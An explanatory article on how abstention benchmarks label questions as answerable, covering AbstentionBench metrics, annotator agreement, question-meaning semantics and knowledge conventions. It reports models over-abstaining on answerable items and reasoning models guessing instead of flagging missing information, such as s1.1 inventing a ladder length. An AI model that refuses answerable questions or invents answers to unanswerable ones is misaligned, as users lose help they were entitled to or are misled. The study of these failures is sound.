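# Establishing whether a question can be answered from the information given

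## The labels behind abstention scores

Large language models, the systems behind assistants like ChatGPT, usually answer whatever they are asked, but sometimes they should hold back. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with this question: "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so any single figure is a guess. A good response asks what the dog weighs or explains that the dose can't be worked out without her weight. Researchers call this abstention, meaning a response that withholds a definite answer.

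To measure whether models abstain when they should, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Each test case, or item, has a question and any text, data or documents supplied with it (the context). It also has an answerability label, which classifies the question as answerable or unanswerable from the information given.

### Two judgements in every score

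Scoring a response requires judging separately whether the item is answerable and whether the response abstained. Either judgement can be hard when the other is easy. In the dog example, the weight is clearly missing, but a model might reply that the owner should multiply the weight in kilograms by five, so a 20 kg dog would get 100 mg. That reply could count as an answer or an abstention, depending on the definition used.

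Kirichenko and colleagues use another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to judge whether responses abstain, and its verdicts were right 88% of the time on a hand-annotated sample. The judge's instructions include each item's answerability label, with a warning that the label can be noisy, so its verdicts are not wholly independent of that label.

How a benchmark classifies responses can change its findings. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked models about additions to the video game Minecraft that postdated the documents supplied. Asked about copper horse armor, one model replied that the game has no such item and that it would therefore provide 0 armor points. Thakur and colleagues class this as a premise denial, since the model had no grounds for ruling the item out, and give it no credit. When they rescored the same responses, with the same answerability labels,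 under a lenient rule that treats premise denials as abstentions, their conclusion about the effect of "thinking" (a mode in which the model writes out its working before replying) changed.

The subject here is the first judgement, the answerability label. It gets less attention than the reading of responses, perhaps because it looks like a settled fact about the item.

### Four cells and four rates

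Crossing the label with the response gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented, for a model tested on 200 items.

| | Model abstains | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled unanswerable | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Labelled answerable | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 68 | 132 | 200 |

Abstention recall is the share of items labelled unanswerable on which the model abstains, here 56 of 80, or 70%. The false abstention rate is the share of items labelled answerable on which it abstains, 12 of 120, or 10%. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on items labelled unanswerable, 56 of 68, or 82%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is 76% here. None of these four measures depends on whether the 108 answers in the bottom row were correct, which benchmarks score separately.

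Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable items. Suppose the same model, which abstains on 70% of unanswerable items and 10% of answerable ones, is tested on 20 unanswerable items and 180 answerable ones. It abstains correctly 14 times and wrongly 18 times, so its precision falls from 82% to 44% even though its behaviour hasn't changed. One model can therefore have very different precision on two benchmarks with different mixes.

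Recall has a different weakness, because a model that abstains on everything scores 100%. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers and gave each to eight recent models in two versions. One version contained the correct option, and the other replaced it with another wrong option. Both included the choice "I abstain from answering". ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1% of the questions without a correct option, the highest rate of the eight, but also on 63.0% of those with one. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra abstained on 1.5% and 0.0% respectively. Across the eight models, removing the correct option raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points. Astra had the largest rise, but at 11.1 points it was a small part of the 74.1%. Recall alone therefore greatly overstates Astra's ability to tell whether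 a correct option is present.

A high false abstention rate need not mean poor judgement, though. A model that has never come across the Arctic finding may be right to decline both versions of the question. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abstaining because the question lacks information from abstaining because it has a definite answer that is beyond the model's ability. An answerability label records only whether the question lacks information.

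Names of measures are not fully standard either. Wilcox and colleagues use "abstention recall" for a measure whose denominator also includes wrong answers to answerable items. If 18 of the 108 answers in the invented table were wrong, their formula would give 56/98, or 57%, while the usual formula gives 70%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Many labels begin as the judgements of two or more annotators, who do not always agree. The raw percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people guessing would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

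kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 items. They agree that 30 are unanswerable and 50 are answerable, and each marks a different ten of the remaining 20 unanswerable. Observed agreement is 80%. Each annotator calls 40% of the items unanswerable, so if they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

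The correction lowers kappa most when one label is rare. If the annotators agree that 78 items are answerable and 2 are not, and again split on 20, ten each way, observed agreement is still 80%. But chance agreement is now about 79%, so kappa drops to 0.05. The low score is fair because each annotator called 12 items unanswerable, and the other agreed on only two of them.

Published agreement between annotators can be modest even for tasks that sound routine. When three annotators in the DeclineCraft study scored 30 answers for correctness, their average pairwise kappa was 0.42, weighted to give partial credit for near misses. Language models scoring the same answers agreed with the humans more closely, at 0.66. The sample is small, and the scores measure the correctness of answers rather than whether the questions were answerable.

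### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues, who work at Meta's AI research laboratory, published AbstentionBench in 2025, and it serves as the running example from here on. They shortlisted 82 existing datasets, kept those in which abstention is the right response to at least some items, and added variants of well-known mathematics and science tests. The result covers 20 datasets and over 35,000 items, some answerable and some not. (Counts differ a little between versions: Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a reimplementation in a public collection of evaluation code, has 39,558.)

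The unanswerable items fall into six groups. Some lack a fact that the context should supply, such as the dog's weight, and others leave the user's meaning unclear. The rest have no known answer, rely on a false premise, have an answer that has changed since the model's training, or ask for an opinion. Every item has a single binary label, "should abstain", which covers more than missing information. For example, one false-premise item asks when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, and no additional fact would make a date the right reply. Some labels came with the source datasets, and Kirichenko and colleagues produced others by cutting text out of answerable questions.

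The original paper uses recall as its main measure because it found precision close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so over-abstention was rare. In the Inspect Evals run, on a subsample of about 2,100 items, Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.657, much like the original paper's 0.66, but a precision of only 0.542, so nearly half of its abstentions were on items labelled answerable. This does not overturn the general claim, since the figure covers one small model and the reimplementation differs in several details, but it is a reason to check precision as well as recall whenever both are available.

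The best average recall in the original study was 0.71, from Qwen2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model. Size made little difference: Llama 3.1 scored 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion. The most noticed result concerned reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1, while accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly in both pairs. The paper gives the average drop as 24%, meaning 24 percentage points, which is about a third of the ordinary models' recall.

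In one transcript of such a failure, s1.1 is given a question about how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is 3 metres above the ground, with the sentences that gave the other measurements removed. In its working, s1.1 writes that the ladder's length is not given. It then tries 5 metres, 6 metres and other values, and finally picks one of the four answer options.

### Newer models

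These results cover models from 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison of matched models is based on two pairs. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with no published counterpart, scored 0.66, about the same as many ordinary models. Work from 2026 broadly supports the finding, with qualifications.

The closest follow-up is *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026). It tested six model families, each with an ordinary and a reasoning version, on 500 items from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench. The ordinary versions did better at abstaining than at answering, and the reasoning versions did worse. Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the items to people, who outperformed all the reasoning models at spotting the unanswerable ones. They scored people against the benchmarks' labels too, so a participant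 who saw a legitimate way to answer an item labelled unanswerable counted as mistaken.

DeclineCraft tested 27 models, 13 of which allow thinking to be switched on or off. When the models had no documents to consult, turning thinking on made correct abstention significantly rarer in 8 of those 13, by 14 percentage points on average. With documents supplied, the effect varied from model to model. Ren and colleagues also found that the effect of thinking varied across 18 models. In the most extreme case, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B solved slightly more hard mathematics problems than the ordinary version, but at recognising the problems beyond its ability it scored 0, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary version. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which pairs images with instructions for robots, also reports less abstention from GPT-5.4 at higher reasoning settings. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs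 each task that an agent should carry out with a version it should decline. The best of 17 leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs.

Commercial models from late 2025 still missed many AbstentionBench items. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, report recall of 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 68% for GPT-5.2, on mathematics problems altered to be unanswerable. On questions whose answers had gone out of date, recall was 73% for Claude, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Gemini. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled such a question "should abstain" if its answer changed between late October and mid-December 2024, after the models they were testing had finished training. A model trained on later data may know the new answer. Unless Pan and colleagues changed the dates, some of the apparent failures on these questions could be due to outdated labels.

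Low recall can also be easy to raise. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) found that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models abstained on just under half of the unanswerable items in their test, with no false abstentions. Adding two sentences to the prompt, which told the model to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain, raised this to 75% and 79%. Ten training steps on a single problem, about a payphone call with the opening rate missing, raised it to 86% for both models, with about 3% false abstention. Li and Gu conclude that the models could already detect the missing premise but were not disposed to act on it. If so, recall in these models depends in large part on how readily they answer.

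All of these numbers depend on the labels being correct, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited AbstentionBench in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* and judged several groups of its labels hard to defend. In the invented table, the model answered 24 of the 80 items labelled unanswerable, and each answer counted against it. If a recheck found that 20 of those 24 items did contain enough information for an answer, the model's recall would rise from 70% to 93% (56 out of 60), with no change in its responses. What is an abstention score worth when the labels are wrong, or when competent people cannot agree on what they should be?

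## What it means for a question to be answerable

A question is answerable if every situation compatible with the information given yields the same answer. The information given includes the context and whatever background knowledge the task allows. Two compatible situations with different answers are enough to prove a question unanswerable. The prednisone question is unanswerable because a 10 kg dog and a 30 kg dog both fit what the owner wrote and need different doses.

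### The compatible-situations test

Linguists and philosophers arrived at this test while trying to work out what questions mean. Philosophers usually identify the meaning of a statement with the conditions under which it is true, but a question is neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a common starting point, C. L. Hamblin's 1973 proposal that a question sets up a choice between the propositions that count as answers to it. Hamblin gave no general criterion for what counts as an answer. His theory accepts "Paul is coming" as an answer to "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" and excludes "I don't know", but it doesn't explain why.

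Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof, in their 1984 dissertation, sorted possible situations (worlds) into groups instead. Two worlds belong to the same group if the question has the same true and complete answer in both. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, writes the resulting test as a formula:

p resolves μ ⇔ for all worlds w and w′ in p, w ≡μ w′

Here μ is the question, p is the set of worlds compatible with the information, and w ≡μ w′ means that μ has the same complete answer in w and w′. Ciardelli defends a later theory, inquisitive semantics, in which the meaning of a question is the set of bodies of information that would resolve it. On this view, anyone who understands a question knows what would resolve it, and an annotator needs to know this too in order to label an item.

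Missing information makes a question unanswerable only if the answer depends on it. If Janet had 12 eggs and ate one, she has 11 left. If we know only that she had "some eggs" and ate one, we can't tell how many she has left, because she would have 4 if she started with 5 and 11 if she started with 12. But we can still tell that she has fewer eggs than before, because that is true whatever number she started with.

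The formula holds trivially when the information is contradictory. If the context puts Janet's starting number at both 12 and 5, no situation is compatible with it, so no two compatible situations disagree. Ciardelli accepts this consequence, but a definition usable for a benchmark must also require that at least one situation be compatible with the information given.

### Where the test can be computed

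The GMAT, an exam for business school applicants, has used the test for years. In a data-sufficiency item, the candidate sees a question and two numbered statements and decides which of them would be enough to answer it (GMAC, *GMAT Data Insights*, 2024). The five options are always statement 1 alone, statement 2 alone, both together but neither alone, either one alone, or not even both together. The candidate doesn't have to work out the answer to the question.

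Kane, in *GMAT Data Sufficiency*, discusses an official question about a race between three teams of three runners. The first five places earn 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, everyone finishes and there are no ties. The task is to determine whether every team earned at least one point. Statement 1 says that no team earned more than 6 points. Since 15 points are available and two teams can earn at most 12 together, the third team must have earned some. Statement 1 is therefore sufficient, even though it doesn't establish who won or how many points each team earned.

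According to statement 2, no two teammates finished in consecutive places among the top five. Call the teams A, B and C. The finishing order A, B, C, A, B obeys this rule and gives every team points. The order A, B, A, B, A also obeys it but gives C none. Statement 2 is therefore insufficient to determine whether every team earned points.

Kane observes that insufficiency is fairly easy to prove and sufficiency is much harder. Two situations that fit the given information but lead to different answers are enough to prove insufficiency, while a proof of sufficiency has to cover every situation that fits. An annotator who marks an item answerable after failing to think of a second answer may not have looked hard enough.

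A computer can check whether a question is answerable if the problem is formal enough. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) represents each problem as a set of variables, the values each variable may take, the constraints linking them, the values already known and a target variable. The problem is underspecified if the target's value does not follow from the rest. Whether it follows can depend on which values are permitted. For example, if Janet had fewer than two eggs and ate one, she has none left, provided that eggs come in whole numbers.

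QuestBench concentrates on problems that one more value would make solvable, and the model has to choose which question to ask to get it. The logic problems consist of rules about an imaginary person, such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then she is stubborn". To build them, a program works backwards from the target property, and from its negation, to find the sets of facts that would establish either. It then withholds one fact and checks that the target no longer follows. The planning problems involve finding the shortest way to rearrange blocks from a partly described starting position. In some, the shortest plan is the same whatever the missing details are, so the correct choice is "No questions needed".

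Preparing the school mathematics problems took people as well as programs. Annotators first tried to solve each problem, and Li and colleagues discarded it if the wording was too ambiguous to solve or the annotator's answer differed from the original. Three annotators then translated each remaining problem into variables and equations, and their translations sometimes differed. The label is exact once the equations exist, but people must first interpret the wording. Most benchmark questions are never translated this way, so their annotators have to apply the test in their heads.

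### Questions with several right answers

So far each question has had one complete answer per situation, but Ciardelli points out that many ordinary questions have more than one. "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" may have several true answers, and any one of them will do. "How many stars are there in the Milky Way, give or take ten?" also has several, because neighbouring ranges can both contain the true number.

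For such questions, two situations may not be enough to prove that the question can't be answered. Suppose a town has three newsagents, A, B and C, and a visitor knows only that exactly two of them stock the paper. Those two could be A and B, B and C, or A and C. Any two of these situations have a shop in common, so comparing them in pairs reveals no conflict. But no shop stocks the paper in all three, so the visitor can't be sure of finding it at any particular shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia article uses a puzzle of the same form to show why theories that compare worlds two at a time fail.

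The definition therefore needs a slight change. A question is answerable if it has at least one answer that is right in every situation compatible with the information given. Where each situation has a single complete answer, the new definition gives the same results as the old one.

### Sufficient context

Most benchmarks supply documents rather than equations. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and passes them to a language model with the question. A context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is "a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C". An answer is plausible if it is of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace.

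Taken literally, this definition is too weak, because a vague context can leave dozens of places plausible. The informal version in the same paper is stricter. It requires the context to contain all the information necessary for a definitive answer, and rules out contexts where that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The paper's examples mostly follow the stricter version, which is close to the compatible-situations test.

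An entailment check tests whether the context supports a known answer, whereas Joren and colleagues check for sufficient context by asking only whether it supports some answer. A context that entails the known answer is always sufficient, but a sufficient context may support a different answer, for example when two people share a name and the answer key is about the other one. On 115 hand-labelled items, an entailment model given the known answers identified 72.6% of the sufficient contexts, and 93.8% of the contexts it picked out were sufficient. These figures are consistent with entailment being the narrower notion, though some of the misses may be model errors.

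A context can therefore be sufficient for a false answer. Suppose the vet's notes give the dog's weight as 10 kg, but she weighs 30 kg. Every situation compatible with the notes gives a dose of 50 mg, so the context is sufficient, even though the dog needs 150 mg. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately, so that they can classify a context before anyone knows the right answer and so that errors in a benchmark's answer key don't affect the classification.

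Three examples in the paper illustrate the definition. In the simplest, the question is where Bob was born, and the context gives only his mother's birthplace, New York. That context is insufficient because Bob could have been born anywhere. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, because the answer then follows from the text alone, though it takes several steps.

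The next question is "What sport does Mia play?", and the context describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this context sufficient because it contains an answer whichever Mia the user meant. This judgment is harder to reconcile with the compatible-situations test. If the user's meaning is part of the situation, basketball is right in some compatible situations and volleyball in others, and nothing in the context shows which Mia the user meant. Groenendijk and Stokhof, in *Questions*, distinguish an interrogative sentence from the question it expresses. In those terms, the sentence about Mia can express two questions, and the context contains the answers to both. A complete reply gives both sports and says which Mia plays each, whereas a reply of just "basketball" guesses which Mia the user meant.

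In the last example, the question is what country Ali lives in, and the context is "Ali lives in Paris". Joren and colleagues call this context insufficient because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, they call it sufficient, since it is then "almost certain" that Ali lives in France. The question is still unanswerable under the strict test, because the context is also compatible with Ali living in Paris, Texas, and taking that train while on holiday in France. Joren and colleagues are relying on a defeasible inference, one that the context supports well but that further information could overturn.

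The last two examples both involve an ambiguous name, but only the question about Mia is answerable. The user who asks it knows which Mia they meant, so they can pick out the right half of a two-part reply. The user who asks about Ali doesn't know which Paris it is and is asking in order to find out.

### Relevance, truth, knowledge and the right response

Answerability is easy to confuse with relevance and truth. The sentence about Bob's mother is relevant to the question of where Bob was born but doesn't answer it. Information can also answer a question without being true, as the vet's mistaken notes do.

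Whether a question can be answered from the context doesn't depend on what a particular model knows. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested in 2024 answered correctly in 35 to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Some of those answers must have come from what the models had learned in training, but correct answers remained common even after the researchers removed questions that the models could answer without any documents. Lucky guesses and partial information in the context can also lead to a right answer that the context doesn't establish.

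Whether a question is labelled answerable depends on what information is given. The studies by Joren and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues both use MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts. Joren and colleagues supply each question with 20 text snippets and ask whether the snippets are enough to answer it. Ren and colleagues supply only the question and still label it answerable, because a unique answer exists somewhere in the world. The two groups could therefore label the same question differently without either being wrong.

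An answerability label does not determine how a model should respond. If someone packing for Lisbon asks whether it will rain next week, no forecast can rule out either outcome, but the useful reply is still a probability. AbstentionBench's "should abstain" label is a judgement about the response, so it may not match a judgement about whether the information is enough to answer the question.

### AbstentionBench's six scenarios

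Kirichenko and colleagues describe their six groups of unanswerable questions as "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive". They fit the definitions to very different degrees.

| Scenario | What makes the item a case for abstention | Result under the compatible-situations test |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified context | The context lacks a key detail | Unanswerable until someone supplies the detail |
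| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | Unanswerable if the possible meanings have different answers |
| Answer unknown | There is no documented, agreed answer | Unanswerable, and further details would not help |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Depends on the date and on what the model has been able to read |
| Subjective | The answer depends on viewpoint or experience | The test does not apply unless the question specifies a viewpoint |
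| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | No compatible situation has a direct answer |

Underspecified context is straightforward, but benchmarks can contradict each other when the intent is underspecified. The question about Mia would be a natural candidate for "should abstain" under Kirichenko and colleagues' description, yet Joren and colleagues count its context as sufficient. Li and colleagues leave this kind of ambiguity out of QuestBench. They call a problem "underspecified" only if it has no solution on a given reading, not if it has several readings that can each be solved.

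Questions with unknown answers are treated as unanswerable, but they call for a different response from questions that lack information. If a dog's weight is missing, it makes sense to ask the owner, but asking a user for more details won't help establish whether there is life elsewhere in the galaxy. Stale questions have definite answers at any given moment, but their labels can go out of date as newer models arrive.

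Subjective questions fit the test worst, because it assumes that each situation fixes an answer. Someone could know every fact about Sydney and Melbourne and still find none that makes one the nicer city. In *Rejecting the Question*, the philosopher Luis Rosa (2025) discusses a related case, comparing the question of whether Arnold Schwarzenegger likes porridge with the question of whether Alice from *Alice in Wonderland* does. Schwarzenegger either likes it or doesn't, and most people don't know which, so "I don't know" is a fair reply. Lewis Carroll's book doesn't mention the matter, so on Rosa's view there is no fact about Alice to be ignorant of, which makes the same reply misleading.

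### Does correcting a false premise count as answering?

The false-premise item about George Orwell and *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* has what philosophers call a failed presupposition. A question presupposes a statement if it can have a true answer only when the statement is true. "When did Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*?" presupposes that Orwell wrote it. The reply that Mark Twain wrote it is a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia article.

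There is still a good case for treating the correction as an answer, because it is definite and true, and a user who hears it has no reason to keep asking for the date. Rosa argues that rejecting a question is a different attitude from being undecided about it. People who hear the question of how bananas fly think every explanation is false, rather than being undecided between them. Similarly, a model that replies "I don't know when Orwell wrote it" would earn credit for abstaining but leave the user's mistake in place. The correction withholds nothing and is the better reply.

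On the other hand, the user asked for a date and the correction doesn't give one. Such items are meant to catch models that invent a date, so a scoring rule has to put corrections and invented dates in different categories. Kirichenko and colleagues do this by defining abstention broadly enough to include pointing out what is unanswerable in a prompt.

That is a sensible way to score responses, but it doesn't show that information is missing. In the Orwell case the model has all the information it needs and must notice an error, while in the prednisone case it must notice a gap. Averaging recall over both kinds of item mixes the two skills. Joren and colleagues avoided this by using only the true-premise questions from FreshQA, a dataset that also includes false-premise ones, so that "insufficient" kept one meaning.

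Sometimes the information given doesn't settle whether a question's premise is true. Ciardelli's example is "What is Alice's phone number?", asked when Alice may not have a phone. The standard repair is to apply the test only to situations in which the premise holds, but this can make a question look answerable when it isn't. Suppose the context reads "If Alice has a phone, her number is 555 0134". Her number is the same in every situation in which she has a phone, yet stating flatly that this is her number would go beyond the evidence. Replying that she has no phone would also go beyond it, because a correction needs as much support as a direct answer. The reply about copper horse armor in DeclineCraft likewise denied a premise without enough support.

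### Partial answers

A single label also doesn't show how much of a question the given information can settle. If the owner adds that the dog weighs between 10 and 12 kg, the dose must be between 50 and 60 mg. This narrows the answer but doesn't determine the exact dose. Whether the range counts as a complete answer depends on the precision the question calls for. If the vet accepts any dose within 5 mg of the exact figure, 55 mg is acceptable for every weight in the range, so the question is answerable. Users seldom state the precision they need, so annotators have to decide it themselves.

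Questions with several parts raise the same difficulty. Suppose a context includes Alice's phone number but not her email address. A request for whichever of the two is available is fully answerable, but a request for both is only partly answerable, because answering a question joined by "and" requires answering each part. The best reply to the second request gives the number and explains that the email address is missing. Under Kirichenko and colleagues' definition, a reply that answers only certain aspects of a prompt can count as abstention, so this reply could earn the same credit as a bare "I don't know".

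## Which facts count as given

The compatible-situations test depends on what an answerer may assume besides the context. Suppose the context reads "The 2015 conference took place in the capital of Kazakhstan", and the question is whether the conference took place in Almaty. Almaty was the capital until 1997, when the government moved to the city now called Astana, so the answer is no. But the context doesn't include this history, so a reader who doesn't already know it can't answer the question.

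### Three conventions

Under a text-only convention, the answerer may use only the context and the language it is written in. The context is consistent with Kazakhstan never having moved its capital, so the Almaty item is unanswerable. A common-knowledge convention adds facts that everyone can be expected to know. The label then depends on whether Kazakhstan's change of capital is one of them, and annotators in Astana and Ohio may disagree about that. An open-knowledge convention allows anything the answerer knows. The item is then answerable for some people and not for others, so its label applies only to a particular answerer.

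Small changes to the item move it across these lines:

| Context and question | Text only | Common knowledge | Open knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, capital of France. Was it in Marseille? | Can't tell | No | No |
| 2015, capital of Kazakhstan. Was it in Almaty? | Can't tell | Depends on whose common knowledge | No, for those who know the history |
| No year, capital of Kazakhstan. Was it in Almaty? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell, unless the answerer knows of the conference |

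Permitting more knowledge can make an unanswerable item answerable, but generally not the reverse. Let T be the set of situations compatible with the text, and K the set compatible with the permitted knowledge. The test applies to their overlap, T ∩ K. Permitting more knowledge shrinks K, which can shrink the overlap, but an answer that was right throughout the larger overlap is still right throughout the smaller one.

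A text can conflict with what the answerer knows. If the context reads "Almaty, the capital of Kazakhstan, hosted the 2015 conference", then on the text alone the capital in 2015 was Almaty. An answerer who may also use history has contradictory information, because the capital was then Astana, and needs a rule about which source to follow.

Labels based only on the given text class the most items as unanswerable. A model that answers one of these items correctly from memory is marked as failing to abstain, which is especially unfair if the prompt encouraged using outside knowledge. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues mix conventions. They label QASPER's questions about computer science papers by whether the given paper contains the answer, but they label questions about current events by what a model could have learned in training.

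### Exams that fix the convention by rule

The English test IELTS has reading questions with three options: true, false and not given. "False" is for statements that the passage contradicts, and "not given" is for those it neither confirms nor contradicts. The British Council lesson plan *T/F/NG (and Y/N/NG) questions* illustrates the rule with a one-sentence passage: "The Wifi code is Dublin." It is false that the code is London, and true that the code has a "b" in it. The statement that Dublin is the capital of the Republic of Ireland is "not given", even if the candidate knows that it is.

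The University Clinical Aptitude Test, which many medical and dental schools use to select applicants, has similar questions with the options true, false and can't tell. UCAT (2023) tells candidates to use the passage, not existing knowledge. An earlier version of the instructions, UKCAT (2017), describes the task as deciding whether a statement "follows logically" from the passage, which is close to the compatible-situations test.

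Even under these rules, a candidate needs some knowledge that isn't in the text, such as how to spell Dublin and that "the Wifi code" means there is only one. In a longer exercise from the same British Council lesson, one answer depends on knowing that "benign" means harmless. A dictionary would supply that meaning but wouldn't help with Almaty, so the line between knowing a language and knowing about the world is usually clear. It is less clear for a fact such as whales being mammals, which could count as either.

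The rule seems harder to apply than to state. In *An empirical investigation of the process of writing Academic Reading test items*, Green and Hawkey (2010) studied four trained item writers and three English teachers new to the job as they wrote IELTS reading questions. One teacher said students "have a hard time" with "not given", and asked what the rule was on using words that aren't in the text. Another found that after rewording an item several times she no longer really understood it. The teachers hadn't seen the confidential guidelines that trained writers use, so some of their uncertainty was about rules that do exist. British Council advice to candidates also says the meaning of "not given" is the biggest problem most students face, and warns that they lose time trying to distinguish it from "false". These are teachers' impressions, and neither source measures how often candidates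 or item writers choose the wrong option.

Exam boards also edit the passages. Green and Hawkey report that, in Cambridge's guidelines for its general English exams, one reason for changing a text is to explain or remove parts that need detailed understanding of a specific topic. IELTS also tries out its questions on groups of test takers before using them. Benchmark builders who take passages from Wikipedia or a search engine have neither safeguard unless they edit the passages and try out the questions themselves.

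### Where common knowledge ends

The common-knowledge convention is the most natural of the three and the hardest to define. Joren and colleagues count a context as insufficient if the question needs "specialized knowledge" that the context doesn't provide. Yet they count the context about Ali's train from Paris to Marseille as sufficient because nobody can take a train from Texas to France, which the context doesn't state either. Presumably they regard this fact as common knowledge, but they don't specify where common knowledge stops. The introduction to their paper instead describes the open-knowledge convention as the ideal, with a model answering if the context is enough when combined with what it learned in training. An annotator following the introduction could label the Almaty item answerable, while one following the definition of insufficient context could call the missing history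 specialised and label the item unanswerable.

Writers on argument have dealt with this problem since antiquity. An enthymeme, in the usual modern sense, is an argument with an unstated premise. Aristotle gives an example in the *Rhetoric*. To show that the athlete Dorieus won a contest with a crown as its prize, it is enough to say that he won at Olympia, because everybody knows that Olympic victors receive a crown. A modern reader used to medals may need to be told this, so whether the argument is complete depends on what its audience already knows.

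Annotators may supply a missing premise only if it is true and the intended answerer has reason to accept it before seeing the question. For the Almaty item, that premise would be "Almaty was not the capital in 2015". If annotators could supply any premise, every item would be answerable, and in more than one way. For example, adding "if the conference was in the capital of Kazakhstan, it was in Almaty" to the context yields a yes, and adding the opposite conditional yields a no.

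Annotators can write down the missing premise before deciding whether the convention allows it. If two of them disagree about a label, their notes will then show whether they disagree about the reasoning or about what the answerer is supposed to know.

No natural boundary separates common from specialised knowledge, but benchmark designers can set one by naming a reference group. The UCAT does this for its quantitative questions, which assume numeracy at the level of a good pass at GCSE, the exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. Designers might similarly allow any fact that 90% of adults in a given country get right in a survey. The threshold would be arbitrary, but annotators could apply it consistently.

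A boundary based on common knowledge suits people better than language models, since a model may recall the capital of Kazakhstan as easily as the capital of France. To match labels based on this boundary, a model has to detect that the context lacks a fact and predict whether an ordinary person would know it. A model could be good at the first task but poor at the second.

One study gives a rough idea of how many labels might be affected. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues gave annotators yes/no questions and passages from two datasets, TyDi QA and BoolQ, without the original answers. Every question had originally been labelled yes or no, but the annotators marked 9% of those from TyDi QA and 13% of those from BoolQ as unanswerable. One question was whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, and its passage was about the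 games but never mentioned Australia. Someone who knows how consoles differ between regions could still answer it.

Outside knowledge explains only some of these cases. Other questions came with the wrong document, such as one about a Major General Douglas that was paired with an article on Earl Haig. For BoolQ, Rosenthal and colleagues had also replaced the original passages with longer extracts from another version of Wikipedia.

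### When, where and by whom

Some of the missing facts are about who is asking, and when and where. Rosenthal and colleagues give the example "Can I get the COVID vaccine?", whose answer depends on the date and on the asker's age, occupation, location and health. A context could describe one country's vaccination rules in full and still not contain enough information to answer the question.

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) studied how often the answer to a question depends on when or where someone asks it. Zhang and Choi collected over 11,000 questions from four existing datasets. Three annotators judged each question, about 9,000 for dependence on time and about 2,000 for dependence on place. A question counted as dependent if at least two annotators said so. Zhang and Choi discarded the 11% of questions on which the votes split three ways or most annotators answered "maybe".

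Zhang and Choi estimate that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set of real search queries, have answers that depend on time or place. The shares in their own collection are higher, at 28 to 36% for time and 37 to 46% for place, depending on the subset. These higher shares overstate how common such questions are, because Zhang and Choi added extra questions of a kind that often depends on time and made the place questions by deleting place names from existing ones. One question made this way is "When was the last time states were created?", for which the answer is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States.

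Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a multi-annotator kappa of 0.62 for time and 0.56 for place. They disagreed on "when were electric trains introduced", which can be about the world or about the asker's own country.

Zhang and Choi had to create questions that depend on place because the original datasets contained few. Annotators working at the same time share a date but not necessarily a country, so they had given the current answer to questions that depend on time and had often rejected those that depend on place as ambiguous. The systems that Zhang and Choi tested in 2021, however, did assume a place. When not told the country, a system that looked up documents gave the right answer for the United States 24% of the time, for India 10%, and for rarely mentioned places 3%, although the US figure comes from only 42 questions.

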